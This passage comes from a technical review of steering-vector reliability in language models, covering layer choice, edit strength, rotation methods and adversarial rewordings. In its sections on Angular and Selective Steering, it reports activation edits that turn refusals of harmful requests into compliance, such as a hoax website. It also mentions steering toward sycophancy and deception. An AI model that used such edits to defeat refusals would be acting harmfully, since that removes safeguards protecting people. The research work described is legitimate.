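In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that a vector would be unreliable in the hidden states used to build it. They used 36 datasets of the same kind and steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 with strength 1. They built each vector from 250 pairs of examples and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

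Braun and colleagues measured how well the examples in a dataset agreed with one another by taking the cosine of the angle between each pair's difference and the steering vector. For the cheerful and gloomy sentences, whose differences were (3, 1), (4, −2) and (2, 4), the cosines are 1, 0.71 and 0.71, for a mean of about 0.8. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. This makes sense, since the average of widely scattered differences may be close to few of them.

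The other sign was how far the two groups separated along the steering vector. The measure is the discriminability index

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two groups' mean positions along the vector, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. In the toy example, the dot products with (3, 1) are 15, 22 and 17 for the cheerful sentences and 5, 12 and 7 for the gloomy ones. The means are 18 and 8, the standard deviation of each group is about 2.9, and d′ is about 3.4. If the groups had the same means but ten times the spread, d′ would be 0.34 and they would overlap almost completely. Braun and colleagues found that datasets with a higher d′ were easier to steer.

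High agreement between the differences does not always mean better steering. The paper compared seven ways of writing the contrasting examples, some of which put an instruction encouraging or discouraging the behaviour before the question. Braun reports in the later thesis that instructions made the differences agree much more closely. With instructions and no answer letter, 10 pairs were enough for a stable vector in most datasets, whereas the plain answer-letter method needed about 150. Yet no way of writing the examples steered clearly better than the others, and each moved between 29% and 43% of inputs the wrong way. The likely reason is that every pair shares the same contrast in instructions, which makes the differences similar even if the behaviour itself does not. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing behaviours when the examples are written the same way than for comparing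 ways of writing them.

The seven recipes also produced quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosines between them from 0.07 to 0.86. The vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, but much less consistently on the same questions. This suggests that better examples alone will not improve steering much for a behaviour that steers badly. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found similar variation when it built vectors from different cues in the prompt. In Gemma 3 12B, three of the four vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, with cosines from 0.49 to 0.82, and the fourth was unrelated.

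### A study in which separation predicted nothing

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and found no relationship between separation and success (correlation −0.045). They conclude that users cannot predict how well a vector will steer from easily computed statistics about it. Braun and colleagues measured something different, which may explain why the two studies seem to conflict.

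| | Braun and colleagues | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | 36 datasets on attitudes and dispositions | 50, from punctuation habits to impersonating Marie Curie |
| Contrast behind the vector | Usually two answer tokens | Prompts that elicit the trait or its opposite |
| Separation | Gap between the groups divided by their spread | Size of the gap alone |
| Strength | Mostly 1 | 1 to 20 |
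| Success | Change in the logits of two answers | A judge's score for whole written answers |

The third row matters most because a gap of 10 is large if each group has a spread of 3 but negligible if each has a spread of 30. The size of the gap can therefore be useless as a predictor even where d′ is a good one. The last row also matters because Bas and Novak correlated separation with the trait score after steering, not with the improvement over the unsteered model, and a model can score highly on a trait it would have shown without steering. They are also unclear about the predictor, describing it in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores.

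Bas and Novak did not test d′, so the studies do not conflict over it. They are in some tension over the size of the gap, because Braun's thesis reports that the better-steered datasets tended to have longer differences between paired examples. Neither study shows whether d′ predicts what a steered model will write at length. Panickssery and colleagues' refusal vector is a reason for caution, because it changed the model's choice between printed options but not its written answers. A low d′ is a good reason to doubt a vector, but a vector with a high d′ still needs to be tested on real output.

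Hidden states can be easy to separate at a layer where steering has no effect. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a classifier that distinguished two groups of hidden states with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but adding the difference of means at the early layers did not affect the output. As with the probes of Li and colleagues, a detectable difference is not enough, because the rest of the model also has to turn it into the intended words.

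Billa instead applies the model's unembedding matrix to the hidden states at intermediate layers and counts how often the correct answer ranks first. Across 24 concepts, the best layer's score predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Some of this correlation comes from concepts that score zero and hardly steer at all. Among concepts that scored above 10%, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models. All the answers were single tokens, such as the name of a continent, so the method still needs testing on broader behaviours such as sentiment.

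### Some kinds of behaviour are harder to steer

Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours in five categories, and the results differed considerably between categories. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it showed the target trait. The table compares steering a model with asking the same model to take on the role.

| Kind of behaviour | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
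| Misaligned behaviour, such as sycophancy and deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results were mixed for the fifth category, style and format. Steering could produce double spacing, for example, but often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

Bas and Novak argue that steering can amplify a disposition but struggles to supply knowledge. The model has the knowledge, since it scored 89.1 when asked to impersonate public figures. But impersonation requires different facts for different questions, and a fixed vector adds the same thing every time. This plausibly explains the low score for steering toward public figures, but the rest of the ranking is less certain. When the same paper varied the strength, trait scores rose and then fell, and stock characters and style cues peaked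 higher than personality traits. Public figures came last in both comparisons.

### From one model to another

The method for making a steering vector can be reused on another model, but the vector itself cannot. The other model's hidden states may be a different size, and even if the sizes match, there is no reason for the same entries to mean the same thing. Tan and colleagues found that datasets that were easy to steer in Llama also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, but two models are a small sample for a claim about models in general.

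*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original papers on these methods had covered only a few models.

DoLa aims to make answers more factual without changing the hidden states. It compares the model's final next-token probabilities with those it would give if it stopped at an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability rose between the two layers. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, DoLa improved accuracy in only two of the ten models tested, from 26% to 32% in the first-generation Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. Accuracy was unchanged in five models and fell in three, even though the researchers had picked the best settings for each model. The paper that introduced DoLa had reported results only for the first Llama family.

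The other two methods do edit hidden states. Both are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector, so that the model can perform a task such as giving antonyms or naming capital cities. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the method adds it to a hidden state. A task vector is a hidden state recorded on a prompt that contains examples, and it replaces the hidden state on a new prompt. Da Silva and colleagues tried 11 tasks and compared the results with the same model's accuracy with five examples in its prompt.

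| Method | Model-task pairs above half of that accuracy | Pairs above 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

Even these results overstate performance, because the researchers took the highest score across the settings they tried. The full search for function vectors covered the layer, the strength and the number of attention heads, but about a quarter of the model-task pairs still reached at most half of the target accuracy. Some models did not respond at any layer. Differences in architecture, such as the number of layers or heads, did not explain which models failed.

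These failure rates don't apply directly to sentiment or refusal, where the vector represents a behaviour instead of a task. For example, Arditi and colleagues found refusal vectors that worked in all 13 chat models they tested. Still, success in two or three models is weak evidence that a method will work in another.

### The same question in other words

Changing a question's wording can also interfere with steering. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested this in five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, using six persona datasets of yes-or-no questions. They compared four steering methods. Three add a fixed direction, taken from the difference of means, the main axis of variation among the activations, or the weights of a probe. The fourth, ODESteer, recalculates the direction as the hidden state changes.

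Three methods were used to alter the questions. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, TextBugger mainly introduces typos, and BERT-Attack hides a word and has another language model fill the gap. All three must keep the question close to its original meaning, as measured by an automatic similarity score. Each method finds the words that matter most to the steered answer and picks the replacements that most reduce the probability of the intended answer, stopping once that probability drops below 0.3.

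This stopping rule makes one of the paper's headline results less informative. The probability of the intended answer fell to about 0.25 or lower in nearly every setting, but the search was designed to push it below 0.3, and could do so by changing the model's own answer without weakening the steering. Two other measures are more useful because they compare the steered and unsteered model on the same altered question: the share of inputs on which steering still moves the model toward the intended answer, and the share on which its effect is smaller than it was before the question was altered. The table gives both for the difference of means on three of the datasets.

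| Model and behaviour | Right way, original text | Right way, altered text | Weaker effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, religion | 81% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, conscientiousness | 97% | 52% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, self-improvement | 88% | 45% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B, religion | 53% | 48% | 87% |
| Qwen3 14B, conscientiousness | 90% | 41% | 89% |
| Qwen3 14B, self-improvement | 81% | 33% | 94% |
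| Qwen3 30B, religion | 63% | 46% | 50% |
| Qwen3 30B, conscientiousness | 49% | 50% | 66% |
| Qwen3 30B, self-improvement | 62% | 50% | 64% |

In the two smaller models in the table, several vectors that had worked on most questions fell to chance or below. The largest drop was 64 percentage points, from 74% to 10%, for the main axis of variation in Qwen3 14B, and none of the four methods was consistently robust.

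The largest model, Qwen3 30B, looks more stable only because steering barely worked in it. A vector that moves only 49% of inputs in the intended direction has no reliable effect to lose. Le and Le also conclude that steering weakens on nearly every input, which fits many of the results for the two smaller models but not those for Qwen3 30B. Any reduction counts as weakening, so random increases and decreases in the effect would give a figure of 50%. The steering effect was also often small. On the original conscientiousness questions, the difference of means raised the average probability of the intended answer from 0.73 to 0.77 in Llama and left it practically unchanged in Qwen3 30B.

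These results show that a determined search can find wordings that defeat a vector. Ordinary typing errors or paraphrases would presumably do so much less often, but the results don't measure this.

### A checking procedure

The examples should be divided into three sets before the vector is built: one for building it, one for choosing the layer and strength, and one for the final test. Tan and colleagues used 40%, 10% and 50% of each dataset, respectively. Without this separation, the best of many settings can look good by luck. The test questions should have the same system prompts and answer formats as real use. Each multiple-choice question should appear both with its original labels and with them swapped.

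Running every test input with and without steering shows the change for each one. It helps to report the share of inputs that moved the wrong way along with the mean change. If that share is about a third, testing 500 inputs will give an estimate within roughly 4 percentage points, and testing 100 will give one within 9. Written answers need several samples per question, because random sampling alone can make one answer score higher than another. Testing them is worth the extra work if the model will write answers in actual use.

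The next step is to repeat the test with random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and to the same tokens. Random vectors can also change the model's behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at strength 16 and by 7.8 at strength 32. The intended vector still moved it by at least 17 points more in the desired direction. One random vector is weak evidence of what others would do, so it is better to use several. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) drew 20 for each comparison and added two stricter controls. It built some vectors from the real examples with their labels shuffled, and scaled others to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The real vectors had an average gain of 0.124 on held-out inputs, while the gains for all three controls were near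 zero.

Finally, the vector should be tested on reworded questions. Ordinary paraphrases and typing errors are enough if users are cooperative, but if users may try to defeat the steering, the test should also include a search for wordings that disrupt it, as Le and Le did. The unsteered model should answer the same reworded questions, so that a change in its own answers isn't mistaken for a failure of the vector. If the vector fails, rebuilding it from reworded examples may help. Le and Le found that this partly restored steering for two of their four methods, the difference of means and the main axis of variation, mostly in the medium and larger models and usually with little loss on the original questions. The rebuilt vector should then be tested on wordings that weren't used to build it.

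## How large the edit is relative to the hidden state

The effect of a steering strength α depends on the length of the hidden state. Suppose the direction s has length 1 and α is 5, so the edit adds a vector of length 5. If the hidden state has length 10 and is at right angles to s, the edited state has length √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2. The concept score, the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and s, rises from 0 to 5/11.2, or about 0.45. If the hidden state instead has length 50, the same edit produces a length of about 50.2 and a concept score of only 0.10. Reaching 0.45 would then take an α of 25.

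Normalisation makes the later layers respond mainly to a hidden state's direction, so adding the same vector has a much weaker effect on a much longer state. Such differences in length are common between models and between the layers of one model, and they sometimes occur between tokens at one layer.

### Why hidden states differ in length

The norm of the residual stream usually grows as layers add to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the growth as exponential in several models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured a 4.3-fold increase in GPT-2 small, 4.4-fold in Qwen3 8B Base and 1.5-fold in Gemma 2 2B over the layers it analysed. The growth per layer was about 11%, 33% and 8%, respectively.

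*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) offers a simple explanation for why the stream gets longer with depth. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already in the stream, the sum after 16 layers has length √16 = 4, and another such vector turns it by only 14 degrees. A late layer therefore has to add a longer vector to have as much influence as an early one, which lengthens the stream further. If each layer instead adds a vector half as long as the stream, again at right angles, the stream's length grows by a factor of √1.25, or about 12% per layer, which is close to the rate in GPT-2 small.

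The hidden state's length doesn't always grow this steadily from layer to layer. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) found that in Qwen2.5 7B it rises quickly in the early layers, levels off in the middle and rises steeply again near the output. Length also tends to grow with model size, according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026).

Compressing a model's weights may also affect the size of its hidden states. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) steered a Qwen model with weights compressed to four bits each, and reports hidden states of length 430 at layer 10, compared with about 50 in uncompressed models. It attributes the difference to the compression. Relative to the hidden states, an edit with an α of 60 in this model was as large as one with an α of 2 in a Llama model, and the two had similar effects.

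The length of the hidden state varies from token to token within a layer. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured this variation at a layer three quarters of the way through each of seven models. For generated tokens, the standard deviation was 11% to 16% of the mean in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, 21% in Gemma 2 9B and 90% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Across all the tokens of a prompt, it was at least 100% of the mean in nearly every model, largely because the first token often has a very long hidden state in Llama and Qwen. Leaving that token out therefore gives a better estimate of a layer's typical length.

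*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that hidden-state lengths varied little in seven models, and less in the wider ones, but it used only 40 prompts per model. Aparin and Gaintseva used ten collections of text, from news to computer code, and found a spread of about 53% at the last token of the prompt in Gemma 2 9B, so similar lengths can't be assumed in every model.

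### Relative strength

The remedy for differences in scale is to report the length of the added vector divided by the length of the hidden state:

η = |αv| / |h|

This is the relative strength. In the opening example it is 0.5 for the state of length 10 and 0.1 for the state of length 50. *How Far Can You Steer?* divides by the average length at the layer, so every token still receives the same vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead uses each token's own length:

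h ← h + η|h|s

Setting η = 0.5 adds a vector of length 5 to the shorter state and one of length 25 to the longer. If a hidden state starts at right angles to s, the relative strength determines both its new concept score and its change in length.

| Relative strength | New concept score | Increase in length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 41% |
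| 2 | 0.89 | 124% |

A small edit is almost entirely a turn. The length hardly changes until the added vector is a substantial fraction of the hidden state.

Natural differences between groups of examples can be small relative to the hidden state. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a model that handles both images and text, and found that the difference of means between fearful and neutral scenes had a length of 33 to 59 in layers where hidden states had lengths of 244 to 391, a relative strength of about 0.14. In that model, α = 1 is a moderate edit if α is measured in differences of means, but the edit is about seven times larger if α is measured in hidden-state lengths. Papers use both units, so readers have to check which one a reported strength refers to.

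*Rule vs. Consequence* used edits 0.09 to 0.14 times the size of the hidden state in Qwen. As evidence that these edits were not too large, it reports that 94.2% of the entries in the steered hidden states stayed within three standard deviations of their usual values. This check is fairly weak, because about 99.7% of entries would fall within that range if their values followed a bell curve, and each entry can be in its usual range while the combination is unusual.

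*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) also found that many effective edits were modest relative to the hidden state, and that large ones more often produced unstable or degenerate text. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the relative strength of the chosen edits had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text, but layers and strengths still had to be chosen separately for each model. Relative strength puts edits on a common scale, but models can respond differently to edits of the same relative size.

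### Turning and lengthening

Relative strength also leaves out where the hidden state pointed before the edit. Let r be its length, c its concept score, and w the direction of length 1 that the rest of the state points in, at right angles to s. Then

h = r(c s + √(1 − c²) w)

Adding a vector of relative strength η along s multiplies the length by √(1 + 2cη + η²) and changes the concept score to

(c + η) / √(1 + 2cη + η²)

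When the added steering vector is half as long as the hidden state (η = 0.5), a state whose cosine similarity with the vector starts at c = 0.3 ends at 0.64 and becomes 24% longer. A state that starts at −0.3 ends at 0.21 and becomes slightly shorter. The same α therefore changes both the direction and the length of the hidden state, by amounts that vary from token to token.

Other edits separate the two effects. Renormalised addition adds the vector and then restores the original length:

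h ← r(h + αs) / |h + αs|

The concept score still varies between tokens, because α is fixed. Spherical steering sets it directly. In the version that Aparin and Gaintseva use, every hidden state turns until its concept score equals a chosen target γ:

h ← r(γ s + √(1 − γ²) w)

Their version with a length factor β controls the length as well:

h ← βr(γ s + √(1 − γ²) w)

For the state of length 10 in the opening example, a target of 0.45 gives the same direction as adding 5s. Addition increases the state's length to 11.2. Renormalised addition and spherical steering keep it at 10, and a length factor of 1.2 increases it to 12.

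Addition can also hit a target concept score exactly if α changes with each token:

α = r(γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

With r = 50, c = 0 and γ = 0.447, this gives the α of 25 found earlier. Aparin and Gaintseva call this matched addition. It gives each token's hidden state the same direction as spherical steering would but lets its length change, so comparing the two methods tests whether preserving the length helps.

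### The case for keeping the length fixed

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, argue for rotation on the grounds that lengths grow with depth, which makes α hard to tune, and that normalisation discards most of the information in the length anyway. Their method works in a fixed plane. One axis, b₁, is the steering direction, and the other, b₂, captures how that direction varies between layers. If p is the part of the hidden state that lies in the plane, the edit replaces it with a vector of the same length at a chosen angle θ:

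h ← h − p + |p|(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

As θ went through a full circle, the models moved from refusing harmful requests to complying and back to refusing. Asked to create a hoax website, for example, Qwen2.5 7B refused at 20 degrees and complied at 200. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent at every angle, but two 3-billion-parameter models produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles, and one of them often slipped into Chinese. Preserving the hidden state's length was evidently not enough to keep the smaller models coherent. A variant that rotates only the hidden states leaning towards refusal was more stable.

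The formula preserves the length of h, although Dang and Ngo say it does not and blame these failures on that. The part of h outside the plane is perpendicular to the plane and does not change, and the part inside keeps its length |p|, so by Pythagoras' theorem the total length stays the same. They assume in their proof that θ = 0 leaves the hidden state unchanged, but it turns p to point along b₁.

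Selective Steering does work better in the paper's tests. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, it got harmful answers to 74% of harmful requests, compared with 13% for Angular Steering. But something other than length must explain the difference. Selective Steering rotates states by a fixed angle instead of to a fixed angle, and edits only layers where harmful and harmless requests fall on opposite sides of zero along the steering direction. The comparison is also weak evidence about rotation versus addition, because the paper reports identical success and refusal rates for plain addition and Angular Steering in all eight models.

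*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Its method turns each hidden state part of the way towards a truthfulness direction, and a gate turns it further if it leans towards false answers. The table compares this method on TruthfulQA with contrastive activation addition and the attention-head method of Li and colleagues. The last column is the share of written answers that are truthful multiplied by the share that are informative.

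| Model | Method | Multiple-choice score | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Unsteered | 38.2% | 48.2% |
| | Attention heads | 42.0% | 40.3% |
| | Contrastive addition | 40.5% | 49.7% |
| | Spherical, with gate | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Unsteered | 39.2% | 74.4% |
| | Attention heads | 43.1% | 67.8% |
| | Contrastive addition | 43.2% | 68.0% |
| | Spherical, with gate | 51.6% | 77.8% |

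Some of this advantage comes from the gate. Without it, the quality of Qwen's written answers fell sharply at high strength. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also used the gated method and could not separate the rotation's effect from the gate's. You et al., however, compared ungated rotation with addition in Llama, at settings that reduced the variety of the hidden states by a similar amount, and rotation scored 8 to 10 percentage points higher on the multiple-choice questions. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) likewise found that a spherical edit did better on its safety measure than a matching additive one.

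You et al. justify preserving the hidden state's length by showing that, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average lengths for true and false answers differ by less than 1% at every layer. This suggests that length carries little information about whether an answer is true. But length could still affect how fluently the model writes, so the result doesn't establish that steering should preserve it.

### The same angle at different lengths

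Aparin and Gaintseva tested the two ideas separately in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The datasets were TruthfulQA, CivilComments for toxicity, and SST-2 and IMDb for sentiment. For each model and dataset, they trained linear probes on the raw hidden states, on the same states rescaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone.

For SST-2 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the three probes scored 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4%. Rescaling never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points, and probes that had only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. Length carried almost no usable information about these concepts, even in Gemma, where it varies most. So the concepts seem to lie mainly in direction, at least as far as a linear probe can detect them.

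In the steering tests, each direction was a difference of means from 256 pairs, and every token was edited at a single layer, three quarters of the way up the model. The tests measured the intended change on the four datasets and perplexity on Wikipedia passages. When the target concept score was low, spherical steering and matched addition caused similar damage. When it was high, spherical steering raised perplexity far more than matched addition did and usually lowered accuracy more on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Both methods give a token's hidden state the same direction, so the difference had to come from the hidden state's length.

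Varying the length factor, β, tested this directly. The table shows the averages for spherical steering with hidden states at their original length (β = 1) and 20% longer (β = 1.2). Perplexity is given as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the intended change is in percentage points.

| Target concept score | Perplexity, β = 1 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Intended change, β = 1 | Intended change, β = 1.2 |
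|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a target of 0.7, the extra length cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, and did so in every run. This is the paper's main evidence against strictly preserving length, but the setting is impractical because perplexity was still 83.5 times its normal level and the intended change was smaller than at 0.3. Raising the target from 0.3 to 0.5 increased the intended change by about one percentage point and perplexity several-fold. At 0.3 and below, where steering raised perplexity only modestly, the length factor made almost no difference to perplexity.

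The earlier table of relative strengths shows how large an edit these targets require. For a hidden state at right angles to the direction, reaching a concept score of 0.7 takes an added vector about as long as the state itself. The edits in *Rule vs. Consequence* were at most about a seventh as long as the state, which changes its length by only about 1%. For a moderate edit at one layer, addition and rotation therefore give nearly the same length. The choice matters more for very strong edits, where a modest increase in length seems safer than none. The best factor is unknown because 1.2 was the largest tested.

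It is unclear why extra length should help. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer hidden state has more room for other information once the concept has taken up much of it. This is hard to reconcile with normalisation, which rescales the state before the next layer uses it, so the balance between the concept and everything else depends only on the angle. Alternatively, later layers may respond badly to an extreme direction, and their outputs may do less harm when they are small compared with the state they are added to. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

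However, when α was the same for all tokens, restoring the hidden state's original length after addition barely changed perplexity, although the edits with and without this step also differ only in length. The paper does not explain why length mattered so much in one comparison and so little in the other. A third method, which turned every hidden state by the same angle and kept its length, did much more damage than renormalised addition at high strength. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to how the turning was distributed over tokens. Two edits with the same average concept score and the same lengths can therefore still differ greatly in the damage they do.

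The findings apply most directly to spherical edits of the residual stream, such as those of You and colleagues, although those experiments had no gate. They apply less to Angular Steering, which edits the normalised copy of the hidden state that goes into attention and the feed-forward network. Angular Steering also changes only the part of the state that lies in its steering plane, so it cannot produce a high concept score when the state has only a small component in that plane.

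Changing the rest of the hidden state can also raise perplexity. Aparin and Gaintseva kept the length and the concept score fixed and rotated the remaining part, w, by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Perplexity rose by 22% to 23% on average, and it rose most when w turned towards directions in which hidden states naturally vary a lot. *One Token Can Be Enough* uses a method called COAST as an alternative to addition. Like spherical steering, COAST keeps the length and sets the concept score to a target, but it chooses among the possible results by penalizing changes more heavily along directions that are prominent in ordinary hidden states.

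## Choosing the layer

Steering at a suitable strength can still fail if it is applied at the wrong layer. In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3 8B Instruct towards conscientious answers to yes-or-no questions. They edited one layer at a time, adding that layer's difference-of-means vector with strength 1. Without steering, the model gave the conscientious answer an average probability of 82%. Steering at early layers barely changed this probability, steering at layer 15 raised it, and steering at some other layers lowered it.

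Results can also differ sharply between nearby layers. In Qwen2.5 3B, whose 36 layers are numbered from 0, the same behaviour was at 69% before steering. Steering at layer 12 left it at 70%, layer 21 lowered it to 61%, layer 23 raised it to 74%, and layer 35, the last, raised it to 78%. Two results for layer 21 differ by only 0.4 points, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap between layers 21 and 23.

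### What changes with depth

A vector can only work if the layers above it process it as the intended concept. Early in the model, the hidden state may still mostly reflect the current word. Consistent with this, Turner and colleagues' "Anger" minus "Calm" vector had almost no steering effect when taken before any layer had processed the words. Researchers have tested this explanation more than any other, usually by training a probe at each layer, but it is incomplete. Billa's probes separated the two groups at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, yet edits to the early layers had no effect. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) found the opposite mismatch. Their probes were best at telling human-written text from machine translations around the middle of the network, with 75% to 77% accuracy, but steering towards human-like text worked best in earlier layers.

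Depth also determines how many layers can still process the edit. An edit to the output of layer 13 in a 32-layer model passes through 19 more layers, which can adapt it to the context and carry it to later tokens through the cache. An edit to the output of the last layer can affect later tokens only by changing which token the model outputs.

Later layers may counteract an edit as well as build on it. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues removed the output of single attention layers from a language model and found that a later layer often changed its output to partly compensate, which they called the Hydra effect. They also found late feed-forward layers that lower the score of the highest-scoring token. If these layers respond to an added vector in the same way, they would cancel part of it, and an edit made after them would avoid this. But McGrath and colleagues studied removals during factual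 recall, so it is a guess that the same happens in steering.

An edit near the output directly favours particular words. Adding αv after the last layer changes each token's logit by its own fixed amount, apart from the rescaling by the final normalisation, so it favours the same words whatever the question. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers for this reason.

This makes the gain at the last layer of Qwen2.5 3B less impressive. In the examples used to build the vectors, "Yes" and "No" were each the matching answer half the time. If the edit acts on the last layer's output, it cannot favour "Yes" on some questions and "No" on others. It can offset a general lean towards one word, or raise the probability of answers that were already more likely. Either would raise the average without making the model more conscientious.

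An ordinary layer sweep cannot separate adaptation, compensation and direct pushing, because all three change together as the edit moves to later layers. A better test would run the steered model while holding the later layers' outputs at their unsteered values. In the notation of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, this keeps αv but blocks any change in R(α). The resulting effect is the direct push, and subtracting it from the full effect gives the later layers' contribution, whether helpful or not. McGrath and colleagues made this kind of comparison for removals, but the steering sweeps here measure only the full effect.

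### Sweeps across models and tasks

Most layers that work well for steering lie in the middle of the network or somewhat later. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards individual users' writing styles and generally got the best results from about layer 15 of 32 onwards. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, searched three models for the best layer for each of 20 concepts, from sycophancy to a fixation on cooking. A language model scored the answers for expressing the concept and for coherence.

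| Model | Layers, as the paper counts them | Best layers found for 19 concepts | Best layer found for a professional tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27 | 14 to 25 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 28 to 42 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 | 24 to 45 | 5 |

The professional tone is probably an exception because chat models already write professionally, so an edit that does almost nothing can score well and its layer hardly matters. The best layers for the other concepts vary too widely for one default to suit them all, though in Gemma 3 27B eight of the 20 concepts shared layer 30.

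Cegin and colleagues report the main exception to the preference for middle layers. They used steered models to write training examples in 11 languages, including Amharic and Javanese, then trained a small classifier on these examples and tested it on real text. One of their vectors, which they called a quality vector, contrasted human-written text with text that a program had translated back and forth. The other contrasted the target language with the other ten. They steered the models at about 21%, 48% and 74% of their depth. The table gives the average gain in F1, a classification score from 0 to 100, over examples written without steering. The prompts contained no sample texts.

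| Model | Vector | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Quality | 4.55 | 3.36 | 3.54 |
| | Language | 3.07 | 2.73 | 2.82 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Quality | 2.29 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| | Language | 2.28 | 1.72 | 2.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Quality | 3.70 | 2.88 | 2.60 |
| | Language | 2.73 | 3.18 | 2.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Quality | 2.53 | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| | Language | 2.63 | 3.08 | 2.77 |

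Editing early layers worked best for the quality vector in all four models, but only by small margins. In both Llama models, editing the middle layers worked best for the language vector. The advantage of early layers weakened when the prompts contained sample texts.

Cegin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that early edits work well because they act before the later stages of processing have settled. Steering, especially early steering, also tended to make the generated texts more varied, which can help when training a classifier. A rough disturbance might also add useful variety, but the study compared steered text with unsteered text, not with text steered by random vectors. A layer that works well for generating varied training data may not work well for getting a conscientious answer.

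The best strength also changed with the layer. With one strength per layer for all languages and both tasks, the best values for the quality vector were 3, 1 and 2 at the early, middle and late layers of Llama 3.1 70B, and 100, 100 and 50 in Gemma 2 27B. All the vectors had length 1. In both models the best value was lower at the late layer than at the early one, even though hidden states usually lengthen with depth and might be expected to need larger values. A sweep at a single strength can therefore pick the layer that suits that strength. This is a reason to search over layer and strength together. Early quality steering helped in 98% of the combinations of model and language when each case had its own strength, but in only 80% with one strength per layer.

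### When the best layer depends on the input

All of these sweeps look for the one layer that works best on average. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) argue that the best layer can differ between inputs even for the same behaviour. They construct a tiny model with a four-token vocabulary and choose its weights so that the best layer alternates between 1 and 2 from one token to the next. This proves that the best layer can depend on the input, but not that it does in real models.

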